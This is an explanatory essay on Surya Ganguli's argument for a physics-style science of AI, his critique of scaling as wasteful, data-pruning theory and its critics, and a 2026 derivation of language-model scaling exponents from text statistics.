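# Surya Ganguli on the science of AI and the limits of scaling

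## Why Ganguli says AI needs a science

Surya Ganguli is a theoretical physicist at Stanford University who studies how large networks of simple units, in brains and in computers, learn and compute. He went to MIT to study artificial intelligence and left in 1998 with degrees in physics, mathematics, and electrical engineering and computer science. An MIT professor had told him to ignore the brain because it would only confuse him, as Morrison recounts in *Mind in the mirror*, a Stanford profile. He finished a doctorate in string theory at Berkeley in 2004. According to the Simons Foundation's *Surya Ganguli, Ph.D.*, he then chose theoretical neuroscience, where experiments could test the theories. He later turned to machine learning, and in 2015 he co-wrote the paper that introduced diffusion models, the technique behind image generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Stanford Medicine's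 *Surya Ganguli* lists him as an associate professor of applied physics and a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He also works with investors. In *Surya Ganguli, Bio + Health Venture Partner*, Pande (2023) announced his appointment at the venture-capital firm a16z that October. Schmidt Sciences' *Surya Ganguli*, the page for a fellowship he won in 2025, lists him at another firm, General Catalyst, and as an associate director of HAI.

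Ganguli argues that engineers are building AI faster than anyone can explain it, and that the field needs a predictive theory like those in physics. He calls this a science of intelligence. It would draw on physics, neuroscience and AI to explain, in a single theory, how brains and machines learn and compute.

### Weights, training and loss

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. It can turn the pixels of a photograph into a guess at what the photograph shows, or a passage of text into probabilities for the next word. It does this with layers of simple units loosely based on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

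Nobody chooses these weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs the network on examples for which it has the right answers and computes the loss, a number that grows with the errors. It then works out which small change to every weight would bring the loss down fastest, and makes that change:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times. The test loss measures how badly the network predicts text or labels that it did not train on. This is the loss that matters in the end, because a network can do perfectly on its training examples just by memorising them.

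Test loss falls with scale in a surprisingly regular way. For a network that has trained on P examples,

loss − floor ∝ P^(−ν)

where the floor is the loss that no amount of data removes and ν is the scaling exponent. This is a scaling law. Similar laws hold for the size of the network and for computing power. With ν = 0.095 and no floor, ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.095), or about 0.80, so 80% of the loss is still there. Halving it would take roughly 1,500 times the data. An engineer with such a curve can forecast the loss of a model before paying to train it, and companies have invested heavily on the strength of such forecasts. The curve gives no reason why the loss falls at that rate.

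### The argument from emergence

Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, bases his case for a science of AI on how AI systems are made. Vision, language and reasoning emerged when engineers scaled up networks and fitted them to data. No one designed the steps by which a network recognises a face. *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI article about his work, contrasts this with a car, whose makers design and test each part. When a network does something unexpected, there are no blueprints to consult. In the essay, Ganguli describes AI as having "large and mysterious surfaces of both capabilities and fragilities" and says there is hardly any scientific understanding of either. The fragilities include errors that no person would make. He also doubts that developers have found the best way to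 instil human values in AI.

The common term "black box" is slightly misleading for this problem. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can inspect the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and can record every weight at every step. The systems are hard to understand because billions of weights interact nonlinearly with one another and with data that nobody can characterise simply. Ganguli seems to agree, telling Morrison that the brain is "still much more of a black box than AI".

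Physicists have dealt with this kind of complexity before. Ganguli draws on Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that explaining how large-scale properties arise from many simple parts is as fundamental as finding the smallest parts. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of any single water molecule. In 1982 John Hopfield used the physics of magnets to explain how a network of neurons could store memories and recover a whole memory from a fragment, and his model led to precursors of today's deep learning. Ganguli's own diffusion work began with the second law of thermodynamics, by which order decays into disorder. He and his co-authors added noise to data step by step until no structure remained, and trained a network to undo each step. Such a network can turn new random noise into a new image.

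Hopfield's model was both an invention and an explanation. Diffusion models support the argument less well, because a modern image generator is about as hard to explain as any other large network, regardless of where the idea came from. The essay's best worked example of how physics can explain learning itself is about why training succeeds at all.

### Why training rarely gets stuck

The loss is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight, and training is like walking downhill. In a landscape with two horizontal directions, the obvious danger is a high valley, or local minimum. Every way out leads up, so the walk stops there and the loss stays high.

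With more directions, such valleys become rare. At any point where the ground is level, it curves either up or down along each direction. If, as a crude guess, these are independent coin tosses, the chance that all N directions curve up is 2^(−N). That is one in four for two directions, about one in a thousand for ten, and about one in 10^30 for a hundred. A network may have billions of directions. Nearly every level point is therefore a saddle, which rises along some directions and falls along others, so there is still a way down.

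The coin-toss analogy is too simple in one respect, because the odds that a direction curves up change with height. Near the bottom of the landscape, most directions curve up, and minima occur there. Ganguli concludes that a network that settles in a local minimum typically has a loss close to the lowest possible.

Saddles cause a different problem, which Ganguli and his co-authors had described twelve years earlier in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014). They argued from statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments that the plateaus around saddles are the main obstacle to training. If the loss curves downward with strength c along the escape direction, each training step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 + ηc. When ηc is 0.001, growing that distance from a millionth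 to one takes about 14,000 steps. The loss hardly changes for most of those steps, so an engineer could easily think that training had reached a minimum. The paper also proposed the saddle-free Newton method, which takes longer steps where the curvature is slight and always steps away from the saddle. It outperformed the existing methods in tests on deep and recurrent networks.

This is the kind of explanation Ganguli wants, a statement about billions of weights that requires no knowledge of any one of them. But he writes only that the intuition "may play a key role" in explaining low training error, which is the easier half of the puzzle. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on photographs with random labels. The network got 95.2% of those labels right, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) by LawrenceC, who writes on the Alignment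 Forum, a website for AI safety research. Training had reached low error, much as the saddle argument would lead one to expect, but what the network had learned was useless for new pictures. The same kind of network does well on new pictures when the labels are true, so any explanation of the difference has to involve the data, and counting upward and downward directions is not enough to provide one.

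### What would count as understanding

Ganguli takes his standard for understanding from Richard Feynman, who held that physicists understand a system if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, physicists have exact solutions for special cases, a range of approximations and a good deal of intuition. If they could find out what a fluid would do only by running the equations through a computer, few would claim to understand flow. Simon and colleagues give the example of the Reynolds number, which anyone can compute from the width of a pipe and the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid. It determines whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, though calculating the turbulent path itself remains extremely hard.

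For AI, the equations are the update rule and the arithmetic inside the network, and everyone in the field knows them. Solving them means training the model and running it. Companies do that daily, but by Feynman's standard their success doesn't prove they understand the model. Understanding would begin when someone could predict what a network will learn, or where it will fail, before training or running it.

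Ganguli expects to understand neural networks through coarse-graining, the physicist's practice of describing a complex system more simply by keeping only what matters for the behaviour in question. He imagines a hierarchy of such descriptions, each trading some accuracy for simplicity. The most detailed would record every weight, and the simplest would be a single number such as the test loss. Understanding a network would mean being able to move between these levels and knowing which parts of the circuit matter for which parts of the behaviour. He hopes this would also let engineers rationally design more robust networks.

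Scaling laws partly pass the test. They predict the loss of a large model before it is trained, but only after someone has trained smaller models and measured the exponent. Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponent from the data and architecture alone, though they say recent work, including a derivation Ganguli co-wrote, has made a start.

### The case for open research

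Ganguli wants universities to do this work. "The engineering of AI is way ahead," he told Stanford HAI, and frontier companies concentrate on performance because that is what they sell. They also have little incentive to share their findings, and he spoke of "walls of secrecy" going up around them. Academic researchers publish their results, so other scientists can check and build on them.

In August 2025 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, launched the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation with Ganguli as director. It has 17 principal investigators from physics, computer science, mathematics and neuroscience, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. The foundation gives such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years and may extend them by three. The members want to know how the structure of data, the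 course of training and the architecture of a network together produce abilities such as reasoning and creativity. One of them, the Stanford physicist Eva Silverstein, told Stanford HAI that the answer might make it possible to build smaller networks with fewer connections. Engineers can sometimes prune connections after training, but they would need to understand networks much better to predict in advance which connections are unnecessary.

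The secrecy that motivates the project also limits it, because if companies do not publish how they build their best models, academics have to test their theories on smaller or more open models and hope the results carry over. Scaling laws give some reason to think they might, at least for quantities like test loss.

### Is such a theory possible, and does anyone need it?

Ganguli concedes in the essay that if the goal is a working product, human understanding along the way is "not strictly necessary (even if immensely helpful)", because someone only has to verify the result. When AI searches for mathematical proofs, for example, a language model guesses the next step, a proof-checking program accepts or rejects it, and the model goes on or backs up. Drug and materials discovery can work in a similar way, with an experiment as the check. Ganguli still wants the understanding for its own sake,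 as most scientists would, but that is a different argument from the urgent one about trustworthy AI.

The history of technology mostly supports the concession. LeCun made the point years before he joined Ganguli's collaboration, in *Yann Response*, a reply to a colleague who had attacked the field for using methods it did not understand. LeCun wrote that the attack was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". Watt's steam engines worked, and the physics of heat came afterwards. LeCun also told the colleague to work on the theory. The case for science still holds where no check exists. A proof checker can pass or fail a proof, but nobody has a program that certifies how a language model will behave in every situation it may meet.

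Simon and colleagues think a theory is already emerging, which they call learning mechanics. One of the fourteen researchers, Mason Kamb, is Ganguli's doctoral student, so the group is not independent of him. They want the theory to start from first principles and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and they would accept one that describes averages. One of their better examples concerns sharpness, their term for the steepest curvature at each point in training. In a bowl-shaped valley of curvature s, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. Once s exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. In experiments that computed every step from the full training set, the sharpness climbed to about 2/η and then hovered there, at around 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Theorists have since worked out why it stops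 climbing, and their predictions of training's path match experiments closely. They cannot yet explain quantitatively why it climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

They also reply to sceptics. Some sceptics complain that decades of work have produced no theory, and they answer that the successful networks are recent and that theorists can now test ideas in quick experiments. They admit that the networks they can solve exactly are primitive compared with language models, and that closing the gap will take considerable time, but partial theories already help. One lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. Others say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. They answer that it needs both, which seems right given the random-label experiment. The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand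 it. They expect the breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, and argue that people who have to oversee AI systems will want a theory they can read.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the Wolfram Language, doubts that the most ambitious kind of theory is possible. He trained very simple systems, grids of elementary rules, by changing one rule at a time at random. They learned their tasks, but pictures of their inner workings looked hopelessly complicated. He takes this as a sign of computational irreducibility, which means that there is no quicker way to find a process's outcome than to run it. On his account, training finds some process that happens to work, as a builder might fit a wall together from whatever stones are lying around. The result is not a neat mechanism, and there is no deeper reason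 why it has the form it does.

If Wolfram is right about networks in general, they inherently fail Feynman's test. But his evidence comes from small systems that look complicated, and a gas also looks complicated at the level of its molecules. He allows for this, saying that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of regularity and that training curves are likely one. He questions whether the pockets will coincide with anything people care about. This is his real disagreement with Ganguli, whose hierarchy of descriptions needs simple levels that also capture reasoning and failure. Test loss is plainly one pocket, but there is much less evidence that a network's particular mistakes belong to another.

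LawrenceC raises a more practical doubt in *Quick Paper Review* (2026), finding the Simon and Kunin paper more convincing that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. LawrenceC argues that, apart from rules for setting learning rates and similar quantities as networks grow, learning mechanics has mostly explained things engineers already knew, and that engineers who work on language models report getting no use from it. LawrenceC still favours investing much more in theory, according to a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, and in a later comment there reports feeling slightly more positive after further reading. The more serious criticism in the review is that learning mechanics does not try to work out what algorithm any particular network has learned, and so cannot serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. Given Ganguli's concession, his case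 is strongest for systems whose behaviour nobody can simply verify, but a theory of averages may have the least to offer for those systems.

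## Why he calls scaling wasteful

Ganguli accepts that scaling works but thinks it is far too wasteful. In his TED talk *Can AI Match the Human Brain?* (2024), he said that the exponents of scaling laws are so small that a slightly lower error might take ten times the data. He called this "unsustainable in the long run", though he said it may bring improvements in the short run, and argued that there must be a better way. He had already told Weiler on the Stanford podcast *Neuroscience and AI* that reducing error by a few percentage points takes ten times the data, and that the next few points take ten times as much again. In the 2026 essay, Ganguli writes that "it should be possible to achieve much more efficient scaling". He made the same case that February in a speech transcribed in dig.watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026).

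He did not predict on any of these occasions when scaling laws will stop, and his argument doesn't depend on their stopping. A power law can continue indefinitely and still become impractical, as when halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a review of the subject, Weng (2026) still describes loss as falling predictably with model size, data and computing power. Ganguli could agree with that. Refuting him would require showing that there is no more efficient way to get the same improvement.

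### Why random data grow redundant

Ganguli thinks there is a more efficient way because of *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), a paper on data pruning of which he was a joint senior author. Data pruning means choosing a smaller, less repetitive training set from a larger one before training. If a model has already seen a billion random sentences, it is unlikely to learn much from another.

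The paper makes this precise with the simplest kind of network, a perceptron, a single unit with N weights that sorts inputs into two classes on either side of a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. Another, the student, is trained on P of these labelled examples to find the teacher's boundary.

A rough calculation shows why random examples are such a slow way to learn. Say the student is wrong about a fraction ε of inputs. A new example helps only if it falls in the region still in doubt, and the chance of that is roughly ε. Each example that does fall there shrinks the error by a roughly constant proportion. Writing α for P/N, the number of examples per weight, and c for a constant,

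random examples: dε/dα ≈ −c × ε × ε, so ε ≈ 1/(cα)

A student with an error of 1% therefore learns next to nothing from about 99 of every 100 new examples. If someone could arrange for every example to fall in the doubtful region, one factor of ε would drop out:

well-chosen examples: dε/dα ≈ −c × ε, so ε ∝ e^(−cα)

The first error falls as a power law and the second falls exponentially. Sorscher and colleagues did the full calculation with the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. They found that the information in each new random example falls towards zero, but levels off at one nat (about 1.4 bits) per example with ideal pruning.

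To choose the examples, they first train a "probe" student briefly on the whole pool. They then rank every example by its margin, which serves as the pruning metric:

margin = y × (J · x)

Here x is the input, y is its label (+1 or −1) and J is the probe's list of weights. An example with a large margin is easy because the probe puts it well inside the correct class, while one with a small margin is hard. They keep a fraction f of the pool and train a new student only on that fraction.

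It is better to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce. In a large dataset, the easy examples repeat what the student has already learned, and the hard ones fix the exact position of the boundary. With little data, a student trained on hard examples overfits them before it has learned the basics. The researchers saw the same reversal when they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This is good evidence for the theory, because earlier work on pruning had missed the reversal, probably by always starting from large datasets.

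If one keeps a fixed fraction of the pool, say the hardest half, the error falls exponentially at first and then goes back to the old power law. To keep the error falling exponentially, one has to discard a larger share of the pool as it grows.

### What the exponential leaves out

Error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, not the number collected. In the talk, Ganguli said that with his method "adding a few more data points could reduce your error", without ten times the data. That is true of the pruned set, but someone has to find those few points in an ever-larger pool.

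Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, analysed pruning in a similar teacher-student model, with a student that minimises squared error. If P is now the size of the pool, the test error falls as P^(−1/2) without pruning and as P^(−1) with the best possible pruning, so ten times the pool cuts the error to a tenth instead of about a third. The faster rate is the best available in this setting, but it is still a power law. The best strategy keeps only about 2N examples however large the pool becomes, so the compute needed for training stops growing, while the work of collecting and ranking data does not. Dohmatob also found that the 2022 recipe of keeping the very hardest examples is slightly short of optimal. It gives an error of about 0.27 N/P, against 0.23 N/P for a rule that leaves out the examples lying almost exactly on the boundary.

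Both results make the strange assumption that the pruning metric is perfect. In this model, a metric is perfect only if the probe's weights point in exactly the same direction as the teacher's, so the probe must already contain the answer. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that the probe passes on some information about the teacher, and say this is why their ideal curve falls faster than an exponential.

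They also analyzed an imperfect probe. If its weights are 10° off, it mislabels about one input in 18. The error then falls exponentially for a time before the power law returns, and with a large pool, pruning below 24% of the data brings no further gain. At 20° the limit is 46%. They found a similar effect in a real network trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The error stayed above a power law when they ranked the images with a probe trained for only four passes through the data, but not when they used one trained for 40.

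In tests on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes), error did fall faster than a power law as the pruned set grew, at least over the range tested. Pruning worked especially well for fine-tuning, the further training of a network already trained on other data. A network pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet did as well after fine-tuning on a tenth of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

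ImageNet itself was harder to prune. Ganguli and his colleagues compared ten metrics. Most did poorly, and the best of the existing ones took a great deal of computing. They devised an alternative that needs less computing and no labels. It groups images by similarity and treats an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group. With this metric they could drop about 20% of ImageNet without losing accuracy. They note that ImageNet's makers had already filtered out many uninformative pictures, which may be part of why the saving was small. A 20% saving is worth about as much as having 1.25 times the data, which helps little under a scaling law where each gain requires ten times the data.

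A year later, Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argued that methods of this kind cannot beat the power law without correction. They studied algorithms that score each example separately and keep the top scorers. This changes the mix of data, so the network learns to do well on an unrepresentative sample, and more data does not fix the problem. When the algorithms keep about 30% of the data or less, most of them do worse than choosing at random, and exponential scaling requires pruning this severe. Ayed and Hayou suggest choosing some of the kept examples at random, a tenth of them in one test, to correct the mix. They got promising results on image classification but do not claim that the correction reliably beats random pruning or the scaling laws.

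The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the perceptron model, the labels have no errors and the student can match the teacher exactly, so the true boundary fits any subset of the examples. Real data include mislabelled and ambiguous cases, and real networks are imperfect, so it matters which examples are missing. The critique therefore weakens the hope of exponential gains in practice more than it weakens the theory.

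### Does it work for language models?

The 2022 experiments were all on images, but much of the money now goes into language models. Some of the better evidence for Ganguli's view comes from fine-tuning. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) cites two projects, LIMO and s1, in which small sets of valid and challenging examples greatly improved the reasoning of language models. Both projects, though, started with models that had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

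Most of a language model's training data is used in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared ways of selecting this data by fitting scaling laws to more than 500 models and expressing the differences as compute multipliers. A multiplier of two means that one selection method reaches the same performance as another with half the compute. That would be a valuable saving on a large training run, but if the multiplier stays at two as models grow, the scaling law's exponent has not changed, and each further improvement still requires the same proportional increase in compute. For Ganguli's stronger claim to hold, the multiplier would have to keep growing with scale.

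The most awkward result for his argument comes from his own university. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a vast scrape of the web. They also trained models on five filtered versions of the sample, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with 330 million weights or more did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version once they had trained long enough. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents with their words shuffled, perhaps because those documents still showed which words tend to occur together.

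The experiment does not test Ganguli's method directly, because these filters remove text that looks bad, while he wants to remove text that is redundant. It also gave the models unlimited computing and a fixed supply of text, conditions in which a developer would naturally want to use all of it. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when computing is the bottleneck. They project that training on the full 240-trillion-token collection would overtake training on filtered text at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, based on the one filter they tested at larger scales. That is about 2,000 times the best estimates for today's largest training runs, which are near 5 × 10^26, so selecting text still helps for now.

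Ari Morcos, Ganguli's fellow senior author on the 2022 paper, has built a company, Datology, around data selection. According to Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need*, Datology filters, rebalances and orders training data for its customers, and also generates synthetic data. Morcos has a commercial interest in the idea, but his work now goes well beyond pruning, which suggests that discarding redundant examples was only a small part of what can be done with data.

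### The comparison with brains

Ganguli's other reason for calling scaling wasteful is that people learn from so much less. In the essay, he estimates that a large language model trains on about ten trillion words and that a person is exposed to about 100 million, a difference of 100,000 times. Reading what the model read would take a person 240,000 years. (In the 2024 talk he gave one trillion words and 24,000 years.)

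An obvious objection is that people start with the results of 500 million years of vertebrate evolution. In the talk, Ganguli replied that each person can inherit those results only through DNA, which holds about 700 megabytes, or the equivalent of 600 million words. Adding that to a lifetime's language still gives only 700 million words, about one fourteen-thousandth of the text used to train the model. This is a good reply about how much information a newborn inherits, but a weaker one about what it took to produce that information, because evolution needed an immense number of lives to find those 700 megabytes. People also learn by seeing and touching the world. Ganguli grants this in the essay but doubts that watching more scenes and objects could explain how people got from Newton to Einstein in ten generations.

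He compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts that training a model can draw, about a million times more. He attributes the gap to digital computing, which uses a lot of energy to flip bits quickly and reliably at every step. Brains use slow, unreliable steps that are just good enough to produce the right final answer. Neurons also add voltages directly, while a computer needs a circuit of many transistors to do addition.

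A training run draws about a million times as much power as a brain, but the gap in total energy is smaller. A run that draws 20 megawatts for three months uses about 43,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 12,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses in 20 years. One trained model can also serve millions of people, though answering them takes more energy. The comparison is rougher than it sounds, but the gap remains large under any reasonable adjustment.

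Ganguli wants a science of "machine teaching" instead of ever more data. If parents taught children the way engineers pretrain language models, they would only read out random sentences from the internet and say what the next word was. Real parents and schools put lessons in a sensible order. When he teaches his son maths, he explains the method, and the boy can then solve new problems without seeing millions of old ones. Children also choose what to learn next, and babies experiment with whatever surprises them. He told Weiler that researchers had not yet got this kind of active learning to work with deep networks, though he thought using human feedback to correct a language model was already a form of parenting. So far machine teaching is more of a research programme than a method. Data pruning is perhaps its simplest part, since it involves choosing the lessons but not explaining anything.

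### What happened next

In October 2024 Ganguli said that AI "doesn't yet do the deep logical reasoning that we can do", but that is no longer true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that a week earlier forecasters were still expecting a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

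Ganguli had at least said "yet", and his essay from earlier in 2026 describes how this could happen. A model that searches for proofs with the help of a checker can also learn from each proof it completes, and so guess better. But the essay also calls leaps like the one from Newton to Einstein "uniquely human", and that claim now looks much less secure. One can still argue that proving someone else's conjecture is different from inventing general relativity, but this is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2024, and he would be unwise to rely on it for long.

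His claims about the resources scaling requires have held up better, although the gains did not come only from the kind of scaling he criticised. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models compute for much longer before answering. OpenAI had previewed o1, an early model of this type, a month before his talk. Both techniques reduce the need for human text, because a model with a reliable checker can produce its own training examples. In that respect they are a step towards the active learning Ganguli recommends. But in OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy rose steadily against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain still took several times as much computing as the last. The companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much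 of the progress since then came from these techniques and how much from larger models and more data.

The spending has not levelled off. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the increase over the previous year at 77%. That money pays for far more than training, including the data centres used to answer users' questions. Single results can also be expensive. According to the newsletter Williams writes for, OpenAI spent millions on its September 2026 solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics.

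None of this shows that Ganguli was right to call scaling unsustainable. Two years later, companies are scaling even faster. Because he gave no date, further spending can't prove him wrong. His claim that scaling is wasteful is more useful, and it depends on whether the same abilities can be achieved with fewer resources. Brains are good evidence that learning can use far fewer resources, but the pruning experiments are much weaker evidence that anyone knows how to build a system that does. Their exponential gains come from perceptrons and image classifiers, and nobody has shown that they carry over to pretraining a large language model.

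## Two theories that predict how networks behave

Until 2026 nobody could calculate a language model's scaling exponent from its training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive it from two statistics of the text. Ganguli is one of the four co-authors. They propose that more data lets a model use words from further back. A model trained on little text learns which words tend to be neighbours. With more text, it also learns links between words a sentence or two apart, and each increase in range makes the next word slightly easier to predict.

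### From correlations to an exponent

Take two tokens, a and b, and a gap of n tokens between them. Their correlation is

C(a, b) = P(a, with b n tokens later) − P(a) × P(b)

If "rain" and "umbrella" each make up one token in a thousand, chance alone would put them a given distance apart once in a million positions. If they actually appear that far apart three times in a million, their correlation at that distance is two in a million. Cagnetta and colleagues computed this correlation for every pair of tokens at each distance n and took the largest singular value of the resulting table, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern. This value falls with distance roughly as n^(−β).

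A model only sees a sample of P tokens, and the counts in a sample are slightly off by chance. As in an opinion poll, this noise shrinks as P^(−1/2), so it takes four times the text to halve it. A correlation at distance n becomes visible once it exceeds the noise:

n^(−β) > constant × P^(−1/2), so n < constant × P^(1/(2β))

The largest n that satisfies this is the prediction time horizon, the number of preceding tokens a model can use given the amount of data. With β = 0.88, correlations at twice the distance are 54% as strong, and the model needs about 3.4 times the data to detect them.

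Looking further back is only useful if the distant tokens help. The conditional entropy, H_n, is the uncertainty about the next token that remains once the n preceding tokens are known. It falls towards a floor as n grows:

H_n − floor ∝ n^(−γ)

Now suppose that the model makes good use of everything within its horizon. Its loss is then roughly the conditional entropy at the horizon, and replacing n with P^(1/(2β)) gives

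loss − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β). The formula has no free parameters to adjust.

The researchers tried it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (how fast uncertainty falls) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (how fast correlations fade) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
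| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent in trained networks | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | about 42 times | about 136 times |

To halve the excess loss on TinyStories, a model has to look about 8.4 times as far back (2^(1/0.325)), which takes about 42 times the data (8.4^1.76). On WikiText, it has to look 13.7 times as far back, which takes 136 times the data. Most of the difference comes from γ, because extra context reduces uncertainty more slowly in an encyclopedia than in a simple story.

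### How well the prediction holds

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on samples of different sizes, tuning each one so that only the shortage of text limited its performance. The main tests used only transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Most followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some followed Meta's LLaMA. The fitted exponents in the table come from the first eight points of the GPT-2-style learning curves, and both ranges lie within the predicted ranges. With twelve points, the TinyStories exponent falls to between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the prediction. The researchers expect the formula to fail once the horizon nears the longest passage a network can take in.

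Small errors in the exponent produce much larger errors in the estimate of how much data each halving takes, because the data must grow by a factor of 2^(1/exponent). The error bars allow a factor of 33 to 56 for TinyStories and 65 to about 390 for WikiText, so the agreement on WikiText is a much weaker test.

The theory also predicts how learning curves for different context lengths are related. Each curve shows how well networks predict a token from exactly n preceding ones as the training data grow. The curves differ because a longer context needs more data before it helps. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing each amount of data by n^(2β) should make them all coincide. For the GPT-2-style networks they do, on both datasets, and the match visibly worsens when β moves outside its error bars. The LLaMA-style network is an exception. On TinyStories its curves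 coincide best with β at about 0.65, though the text itself gives 0.88. Putting 0.65 into the formula would predict an exponent of 0.25, yet the network's overall loss still agrees with 0.185. The researchers leave this discrepancy unexplained, although the same β is supposed to determine both how the curves coincide and how the overall loss falls.

γ is also hard to measure. There are far too many possible ten-token passages to count how often each occurs, so the researchers trained networks and watched their losses on short contexts settle as the data grew. Several kinds of model approached the same curve, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in the text. This is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. But finding it still requires training at least one good model, so the theory doesn't quite predict, before any training,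 what a network will learn. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ uses only the three context lengths for which the losses had clearly settled.

The tests were small. The standard GPT-2-style network had about 98 million weights and the largest had 600 million. The horizons reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process passages of more than 100,000. If the TinyStories law held throughout, 100,000 times the data would extend the horizon nearly 700-fold, to tens of thousands of tokens. But it may not hold that far. In WikiText, the correlations start to fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the formula implies that the exponent could change once a model has enough data to learn from correlations past that point. The theory also covers only training limited by data, so it does not predict how loss falls with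 more weights or computing.

Finally, there is the assumption that a network learns quickly within its horizon. If the loss from using nearby tokens badly falls as P^(−δ), the slower of the two processes sets the pace:

scaling exponent = the smaller of δ and γ/(2β)

Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. In each case, that loss fell faster than the predicted overall rate, as the theory requires. They expect shallow networks and older statistical methods not to meet this condition, because there would be too many possible contexts for them to handle.

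### Power laws from data that contain none

The derivation traces a power law in the loss to power laws in language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated walks that moved to a random neighbour at each step, and trained a small transformer to predict the next point. These walks contain no power laws, since the points have similar numbers of links and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The transformer's excess loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, so 2.5 times the data halved it. Predicting from counts of the moves would give an exponent of 1.

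A power law in the loss therefore doesn't prove that there are power laws in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues could still be right about language. In a random walk only the current point matters, so there is no horizon to extend, and the model can learn only by making better use of one token. The experiment therefore measures what Cagnetta and colleagues call δ. Loss falls much faster with an exponent of 0.75 than with 0.185, so if something similar held for text, the growth of the horizon would still be the bottleneck.

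Another experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that the growing horizon sets the exponent for real text. They generated artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, using the frequencies of token pairs in real text. Small transformers trained on it had an average data exponent of 0.55, compared with 0.41 for real text under the same settings. If the idea is right, one would expect a bigger change when every longer link disappears. The comparison is indirect, because these networks saw their data only once and the networks discussed above made many passes over theirs, but the discrepancy deserves a direct test.

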